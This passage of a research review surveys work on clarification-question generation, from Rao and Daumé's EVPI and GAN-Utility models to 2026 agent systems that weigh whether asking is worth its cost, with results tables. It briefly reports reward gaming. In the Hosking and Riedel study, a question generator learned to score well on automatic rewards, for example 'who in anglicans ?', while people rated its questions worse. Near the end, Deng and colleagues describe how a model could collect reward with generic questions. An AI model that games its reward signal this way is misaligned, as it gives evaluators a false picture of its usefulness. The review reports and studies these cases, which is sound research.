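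Other outputs were broken. About a set of cleaning cloths, the full model asked, "will this work with the scooba mop mop mop mop mop mop mop". On StackExchange, it often wrote a placeholder instead of a technical term because its vocabulary left out rare words. It asked a poster with installation problems for the output of a command, but the command's most important word was missing. The models also asked about details the text already gave. All three asked about the king size of a duvet cover described as full size.

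*Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models*, by Hosking and Riedel, gives another reason for caution about learned rewards. They trained a model to write reading-comprehension questions, then tuned it with several rewards, including one from an adversarial scorer. The tuned models generally did better on the measures used as rewards, but people liked their questions less. With all the rewards combined, the average rating on a five-point scale fell from 3.34 to 2.89 for fluency and from 3.12 to 2.82 for relevance. One model, rewarded when a question-answering program succeeded, produced "who in anglicans ?", which points the program to the answer but is not a proper question. Rao and Daumé's human ratings went up on Amazon, so their reward did not fail in this way there. They had no human ratings on StackExchange, so such a failure would have been harder to notice.

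### Choosing how specific a question should be

GAN-Utility gives its user no control over how specific a question is. Rao argues in her dissertation that the right level of specificity depends on the situation, and that an agent helping with a technical problem, for example, should start with broad questions and narrow them later. She built a version that takes the desired level as an input. Cao, Rao and Daumé (2019) presented the approach in a workshop paper, *Controlling the Specificity of Clarification Question Generation*.

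The model needed training questions labeled "generic" or "specific". Workers found it hard to judge a question in isolation, so Rao showed them two questions about the same product and asked which was more specific. Five workers judged each pair. A question gained a point when a worker judged it more specific and lost one when a worker judged it less specific, with more reliable workers' judgments given more weight. Rao labeled a question "generic" if its average score was below zero. Of the 3,310 questions labeled this way, 2,034 were generic.

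Rao then trained a classifier on these questions to label the rest of the training data, more than 100,000 questions. The classifier used features such as the words in the question, their parts of speech, and how rare they are in product descriptions. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 61% for calling every question generic, so the labels are informative but noisy. Rao added a generic or specific marker to each product description and retrained the question generators, so that changing the marker at test time should change the kind of question they produce.

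She compared the outputs separately with the generic and the specific human questions, using BLEU:

| Method | Against generic questions | Against specific questions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 12.61 | 1.41 |
| GAN-Utility | 12.01 | 2.69 |
| Imitation with marker | 12.61 | 4.45 |
| GAN-Utility with marker | 12.84 | 2.95 |

The marker makes the most difference for specific questions, where the simple imitation model gains far more than GAN-Utility. For specificity, labelling the training data may therefore work better than adversarial training with hypothetical answers. Zhang and Zhu cite the work with Cao as evidence that the answer-based method can do worse under some conditions, and they left answers out of their own system.

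The same classifier labelled the training questions and sorted the human questions for the test, which weakens the evidence. A model could do well by learning the classifier's mistakes, and Rao reports no human ratings to rule this out. The example questions also vary in quality. For a mattress, the imitation model asked "does it come with a cover?" with the generic marker and "does this mattress come with a box spring?" with the specific one. For a replacement blade for a meat grinder, its generic question was "does it come with a blade?", although the product was itself a blade.

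### Comparing a text with others like it

None of these systems has an explicit way to check what a text lacks. Rao writes in the dissertation's final chapter that finding what is missing requires knowing what should have been there, and suggests drawing on outside knowledge about the subject. In *Ask what's missing and what's useful* (2021), Bodhisattwa Prasad Majumder, Rao and colleagues got this knowledge from similar texts. Rao was by then at Microsoft Research, where Majumder was an intern, and Daumé was not involved.

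Their system extracts key phrases and any related verbs from a product's description and from earlier questions about the product. It does the same for all products of the same type, such as digital SLR cameras, and keeps the more frequent phrases. Items on this larger list that aren't on the product's own list count as missing. BART, a language model already trained on a large amount of general text, then turns the missing items into a question. As it writes, a classifier steers its word choice towards useful questions. The classifier learned from 5,000 questions that people had rated by how useful the answer would be to buyers, so the likely answer still matters, although the system never generates one.

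Majumder and colleagues tested this on Amazon's Electronics category. For 300 products, workers judged whether each question asked for missing information and chose the more useful of two questions from different systems.

| System | BLEU-4 | Asks for missing information | Workers preferring the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-Utility | 14.23 | 0.81 | 77% |
| BART alone | 15.98 | 0.77 | 66% |
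| BART with missing items | 16.87 | 0.87 | 61% |
| Full system | 18.55 | 0.89 | |

Part of the lead over GAN-Utility comes from BART's pretraining, which GAN-Utility lacked. But pretraining was not enough, since BART alone was worse than GAN-Utility at generating questions about missing information. Adding the list of missing items raised the score from 0.77 to 0.87. For a pair of Nikon binoculars, GAN-Utility generated only "price?", while the full system generated "Is it center focused, or do you have to focus each eye individually?"

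The workers may have preferred the full system's questions partly because they were longer. The questions averaged 12.3 words, about twice the length of those from the two simpler BART versions, and people tended to rate longer questions as more useful. The longer questions may have been better, or may just have looked more thorough.

A second test used chats in which one person helps another with Ubuntu. GAN-Utility could not be included because it needs answers for training. Workers preferred the full system to BART alone 85% of the time, although the full system's questions were less fluent. One of its outputs was "Can you try rebooting from the start and removing the software after installation?" The filter for the 2018 data would have removed this output because it is a suggestion.

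Majumder and colleagues ran another experiment that bears on the Ubuntu and Windows problem. They added key phrases from 100 newer laptop accessories to the list for that category, without retraining anything. For 28 of 50 test products, the system then picked one of the new items to ask about. It can therefore ask about things missing from its original list if someone supplies descriptions of similar products that mention them. The method misses an important fact when every description omits it and no earlier question has raised it. It can also treat an irrelevant difference as a gap. For example, its list of missing items for the Nikon binoculars included "digital camera".

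### Unfinished work

Rao and Daumé hoped to put a question generator on a real platform such as StackExchange or Amazon to learn how useful it would be in practice. They also wanted to add product photographs to its input. Rao gives the example of a cookware set whose description doesn't mention a ladle. If a photograph showed the ladle, a system that could process images would not ask about it.

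Most of the other plans in Rao's dissertation involve helping someone in the middle of a task. An email program could detect that a meeting invitation has no location, and a search engine could ask which region a query about petrol prices refers to. A conversation is harder because one answer may not be enough. If the robot from her opening example is told that the coffee mug is black and then finds several black mugs, it has to ask again. Rao suggests extending the EVPI approach with reinforcement learning to handle such exchanges, because the 2018 model values each question separately.

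She also wanted methods that need less data, such as training a model on a large dataset from one field and adjusting it with a small one from another. Evaluation remained a problem throughout. In 2019, Rao and Daumé saw some correlation between the automatic scores and the human ratings, but not enough to rely on the automatic scores alone.

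## How other researchers used and tested the work, 2018 to 2026

The 2018 paper was named one of three best long papers at that year's ACL conference. Synced (2018), a technology news site, reported that the conference had accepted 258 of 1,018 long papers. ACL's announcement, *Best Papers* (2018), lists the winners without giving reasons. In the UMIACS announcement, Rao said the work could be used in machines that provide technical support and in tools that help online sellers write more complete product descriptions. Later research drew more on the paper's data and its statement of the problem than on its ranking model.

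### More data, and a re-test

Kumar and Black (2020), in *ClarQ*, set out to replace the StackExchange data because they thought its simple extraction rules let in too much noise and its three similar sites gave too narrow a range of questions. They also considered the Amazon data a poor substitute, because a product description is not a request for an answer and so has no gap to fill. That objection goes too far, since the description of the non-stick pans left out whether they worked on an induction hob, which a shopper needed to know.

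Kumar and Black used a classifier instead of rules to decide whether a comment is a clarification question. They started with about 900,000 posts and treated the last comment on each as a clarification question if it had a question mark. For negative examples, they used random questions from the same site. They then trained the classifier five times, each time keeping only the 40% of correctly recognised questions it was most confident about. On 700 comments labelled by hand, this raised precision, the share of accepted comments that really were clarification questions, from 74% to 83%. But recall, the share of real clarification questions it found, fell from 60% to 27%. Five more rounds, which gradually put examples back, raised recall to 41% with precision at 82%. The final classifier accepted about 2.08 million of 6.19 million comments, from 173 sites.

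ClarQ is far larger and more varied than the 2018 data, but it isn't clearly cleaner. Its 82% precision is below the 91% that crowd workers found in Rao and Daumé's sample, although the two checks used different comments and judges. ClarQ also pairs each question with an answer to the original post rather than with the author's reply to the question, so researchers can't use it to train the EVPI model's answer network.

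To show that the questions were useful, Kumar and Black had a program pick the right answer to a post from a list of 100. Adding the clarification question to the post raised the program's success rate from 75.1% to 79.1%. The program never saw a reply to the question, so the gain probably came from words in the question itself that point to the right answer.

Kumar, Raunak and Callan used the original data in *Ranking Clarification Questions via Natural Language Inference* (2020). They treated ranking as natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They reported relative gains of 40% and 60% in p@1. If the baseline was the EVPI model, a 40% gain would raise its score on the "best" measure from 27.7 to about 39, still well below the 72 for always choosing the original question.

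In 2020, Hamed Zamani and colleagues also applied the idea of utility to web search. They trained a model to write clarification questions, using records of how people reworded their queries. They then tuned it with reinforcement learning to maximise a clarification utility, an idea they credited to Rao and Daumé. A reworded query often contains what the first one left out, so these records provide some of the missing information that authors' replies provide in the forum data.

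### Measuring what an answer changes

Rao and Daumé used a neural network to estimate an answer's utility, meaning how much it would add. In *Alexpaca*, Toles, Huang and colleagues (2023) measured an answer's effect directly. They objected that human ratings, which Rao and Daumé relied on in 2019, are expensive and hard to compare between experiments.

Their test uses trivia questions that take several facts to answer, such as "When was the composer of 'Persian Surgery Dervishes' born?" They delete one of the facts, for example the sentence that gives Terry Riley's date of birth, and a language model has to ask for it. A second model replies by choosing from a list of about 40 facts. A third then tries the trivia question with and without the reply. The value of the clarification question is the difference:

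Δr = R(x + f) − R(x)

Here x is the incomplete text, f is the fact that comes back, and R is the final answer's score against the correct one. Unlike the 2018 formula, this one subtracts the score the answer would get without asking the question. It also requires a known correct answer, which trivia collections include but forum posts usually lack.

Toles and colleagues found that questions from GPT-4, then a leading model, recovered 53% as much of the missing information as questions written by a person. Questions from smaller open models recovered 14% as much. To improve one of these models, Llama 3 8B, they had it write up to 40 questions for each example, kept those whose reply was the deleted fact, and trained the model on them. The resulting model, Alexpaca, recovered about 28% more information than the original.

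Toles and colleagues used Δr to grade the questions but not as the training signal. It would have been a sparse signal, because only about 28% of the examples had any reply that could improve the final answer. In the others, the third model might already know the missing fact or not need it. Toles and colleagues also assumed no penalty for asking and did not address whether to ask at all.

### How often assistants ask

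That decision matters more for agents, programs that use a large language model to carry out tasks with other software. An agent that guesses wrongly may book the wrong flight or delete the wrong file. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports how often three models asked for help when given office tasks with missing details, over 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to ask late, on average after 43% and 50% of their actions respectively. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the figures are better evidence of how much models differ than of how the latest ones behave.

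*Beyond Correctness* (2026) found that agents that write database queries often stopped asking questions while a request was still ambiguous. Making agents ask more does not solve this problem. When told to ask two questions, they mostly asked about real ambiguities. When told to ask ten, they asked on average 4.8 questions about real ambiguities, 2.9 about things that didn't matter, and 1.8 that the user couldn't answer. *Asking What Matters* reports a similar pattern in software tasks, where performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions rose.

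How often a model asks questions is a poor measure of how well it judges when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a trained agent that asks for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions, and compares it with other methods. Some of these methods ask at similar rates but differ considerably in how well they tell vague instructions from complete ones.

### Putting a price on a question

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 make the decision with the parts that the 2018 formula left out: a choice between actions and a cost of asking. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use this rule:

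net value of q = sum over answers y of P(y | q) × V(b_y) − V(b) − c

V(b) is the expected value of the best action given the agent's current beliefs b about what the user wants. V(b_y) is the same quantity after the answer y, and c is the penalty for asking a question. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, or acts at once if no question has a positive net value. In the earlier two-repair example, learning Terry's version of Ubuntu was worth 0.4 to Parker, so he should ask if the penalty is less than 0.4.

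A language model estimates the probability of each thing the user might want, predicts the replies to a question, and revises its probabilities after each predicted reply. Dong and colleagues allow only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions to keep the calculation manageable.

One of Dong and colleagues' tests mixes two guessing games. Naming the right animal out of 100 is worth 1 point, and naming the right disease out of 15 is worth 10. Although the penalty per question is the same, the agent keeps asking longer about diseases because a mistake there loses more. A rule that stops at a fixed level of confidence can't make this distinction. The table compares the agent's reward with the best alternative's at each penalty, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. Dong and colleagues chose the alternatives' settings separately for each penalty, which gave those methods the benefit of hindsight.

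| Cost per question | Best alternative | Its reward | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Always ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

Dong and colleagues' method loses at the two highest costs, although they describe it as adapting smoothly to the cost. At 0.20, it would have done better to ask nothing, so it must have overestimated the value of some questions. The rule depends on the model's probabilities, which they found less reliable for diseases than for animals.

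Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, apply EVPI to software commands. Their system, SAGE-Agent, lists the commands a request might mean and gives each a probability. A question's EVPI is how much the reply is expected to raise the probability of the most likely command. If a user says "text Maya" and Maya has a home number and a work number, each command has a probability of 0.5. Asking which number to use would raise this to 1, so the EVPI is 0.5. If the user says "call Alex from work" and only one Alex has a work number, no question is needed.

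SAGE-Agent applies no penalty to the first question about a detail, but subtracts one from the score of each later question about it. It stops asking when the best remaining score is less than a tenth of the probability of the most likely command. It treats every wrong command as equally bad, so it can't take more care over a bank transfer than over a text message.

Suri and colleagues tested it on requests about documents, cars, stocks, travel and files, with a language model playing the user. The table shows the proportion of commands that GPT-4o got completely right with each method, and the average number of questions per task.

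| Method | Ambiguous: correct | Ambiguous: questions | Complete: correct | Complete: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted agent that may ask | 42.9% | 2.68 | 61.2% | 2.15 |
| Same, with details of each command | 55.7% | 2.56 | 68.1% | 2.10 |
| Questions chosen by information gain | 45.6% | 3.42 | 67.0% | 2.94 |
| SAGE-Agent | 59.7% | 1.39 | 71.7% | 1.08 |

SAGE-Agent gets more commands right with about half as many questions. It is less good at recognising when no question is needed, and asks an average of 1.08 questions about requests that already contain everything it needs, compared with 1.39 about ambiguous ones.

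### Acting first and being corrected

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a system that decides whether to ask the user a question or act first. Acting and letting the user object is sometimes the easiest way to find out what they want. REVOIR uses a language model to propose several things the user might mean. For each, it simulates the user's reply to a question and estimates how good the resulting action would be. If the user can correct a mistake, it also simulates the correction that would follow from acting now. It asks only if asking has the higher net value.

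In one test, an agent cooks in a simulated kitchen for a user with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many. REVOIR also beat an agent that always asks by around six percentage points. These figures depend on showing REVOIR examples of other users' preferences. Without them, it satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as the agent that always asks, but asked one-eleventh as many questions.

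In a second test, on ambiguous factual questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR, which chooses questions by their value, with two versions based on uncertainty. One prefers the question that should reveal the most about the user's meaning, whether or not this would improve the answer. The other asks until its uncertainty falls below a set level. With GPT-5.4-mini, both came close to REVOIR in correctness when the agent's first answer was final, but they needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In a test with a smaller model where the user could correct the answer, REVOIR relied on corrections and asked fewer questions, while every other method asked more.

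The same experiments show that extra reasoning alone doesn't produce this judgement. An ordinary GPT-5.4-mini agent asked very few questions once its reasoning effort was set above "low", and its answers improved little. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues conclude that such models spend the extra effort composing an answer rather than considering whether they need more information. They used simulated users, and they call tests with real people an important next step.

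These systems resemble the 2018 model, but the researchers who built them credit their calculations to other work. Suri and colleagues, four of whom work at Adobe and two at Rao and Daumé's university, cite the 2018 paper as early work on ranking questions but credit EVPI to the literature on decision theory. Neither Dong and colleagues nor Nguyen-Hien and colleagues cite the 2018 paper, and both groups trace their calculations to books and papers from the 1960s.

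### CLAIM: disagreement as a sign of missing information

Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, do cite the 2018 paper, as a classic example of choosing questions by their utility. Their own measure is disagreement between models. Five language models answer the same request, and a program groups the answers by meaning. The spread of answers over the groups gives the entropy:

E = − sum over groups i of p_i × log p_i

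Here p_i is the share of answers in group i. If all five models agree, the entropy is 0. If they split two, two and one over a request such as "Recommend some coffee shops", it is 1.05. CLAIM treats an entropy of 0.45 or more as a sign that the request needs clarification. With five answers, any disagreement meets this threshold, since a four-to-one split gives 0.50. A separate model judges whether the request lacks something important, and another decides if that judgment conflicts with the entropy test.

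If the request needs clarification, a language model writes three questions, each about a different kind of missing information, and a simulated user reply to each. The five models then answer the request again with each reply added, and CLAIM chooses the question that reduces the entropy most. Like the 2019 system, it uses one reply per question instead of averaging over many. It also favours questions that make the models agree, even if their answers are no more useful. For example, if someone asks for gift ideas, learning the recipient's favourite colour might make all five models suggest a scarf, but a scarf may still be a poor gift for that person.

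This procedure is too slow to run for every user, so Yang and colleagues used it to create about 10,000 training examples for a single smaller model. They trained it first by imitation, then by reinforcement learning. The table shows how often each model was right about whether to ask, and how often another language model judged its question to be about the same missing detail as the reference question. ClariLM is an earlier system trained on about 120,000 examples, and the Qwen3 models had no special training.

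| Model | ClariLM test: whether to ask | ClariLM test: right detail | IN3: whether to ask | IN3: right detail | CLAMBER: whether to ask | CLAMBER: right detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 55.7 | 21.2 | 82.9 | 31.6 | 53.1 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.9 | 54.4 | 84.3 | 60.0 | 57.8 | 56.4 |
| ClariLM | 81.3 | 52.5 | 89.7 | 66.3 | 64.2 | 62.9 |
| CLAIM, imitation only, no entropy-based choice of question | 77.7 | 43.1 | 80.6 | 50.5 | 60.4 | 45.0 |
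| CLAIM, imitation only | 79.6 | 55.2 | 85.2 | 71.6 | 62.0 | 62.3 |
| CLAIM | 81.9 | 56.8 | 87.0 | 63.2 | 65.2 | 63.7 |

CLAIM roughly matches ClariLM with a twelfth of the examples. However, the IN3 scores for deciding whether to ask a clarification question are not very informative. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 108 instructions, 95 of them vague. On such a set, a model that always asked would be right 88% of the time, slightly more often than CLAIM.

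### Whether the trained ranker is obsolete

There is a strong case that large language models have made the 2018 ranker obsolete, because they can write new questions instead of only reordering old ones. REVOIR and the agent by Dong and colleagues also need no training on forum data, because the language model supplies the possible answers and their values. On the ClariLM test, even without special training, Qwen3-32B finds the right missing detail almost as often as CLAIM. When people compared CLAIM's questions with those from larger models that had no special training, they often found them equally useful.

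Yang and colleagues left EVPI rankers out of their comparison because a ranker needs a ready-made list of questions and CLAIM does not. That is a good practical reason to prefer a language model, but their comparison doesn't show whether a ranker or a language model would choose better from the same list.

A model that can write ten sensible questions still has to choose one, and CLAIM's results suggest that this choice matters. When Yang and colleagues removed the entropy-based choice but kept the rest of the imitation training, the share of questions about the right detail fell by 12 to 21 percentage points on the three tests. The language model wrote the candidate questions in both cases, so the drop came from choosing worse questions among them.

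Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, compared two ways of valuing a question during training. They trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of an agent handling customer requests for a shop. One version was rewarded when the reply raised the model's estimated probability of the customer's true goal. The other was rewarded when a language model judged the question to be good. Both raised the agent's success rate on shop requests from 16.5% to 18.3%. On airline requests, which were not part of the training for either version, the first raised the success rate from 14.3% to 17.3% and the second lowered it to 8.0%. There were only 50 airline tasks, so the gap between the two versions is about five tasks.

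Deng and colleagues, who cite Rao and Daumé only in passing, also had the problem of generic questions. If the simulated customer revealed the goal in reply to any question, the model could earn its reward without learning to ask specific ones. They therefore trained the model with a customer that gives details only when the question is specific and relevant.
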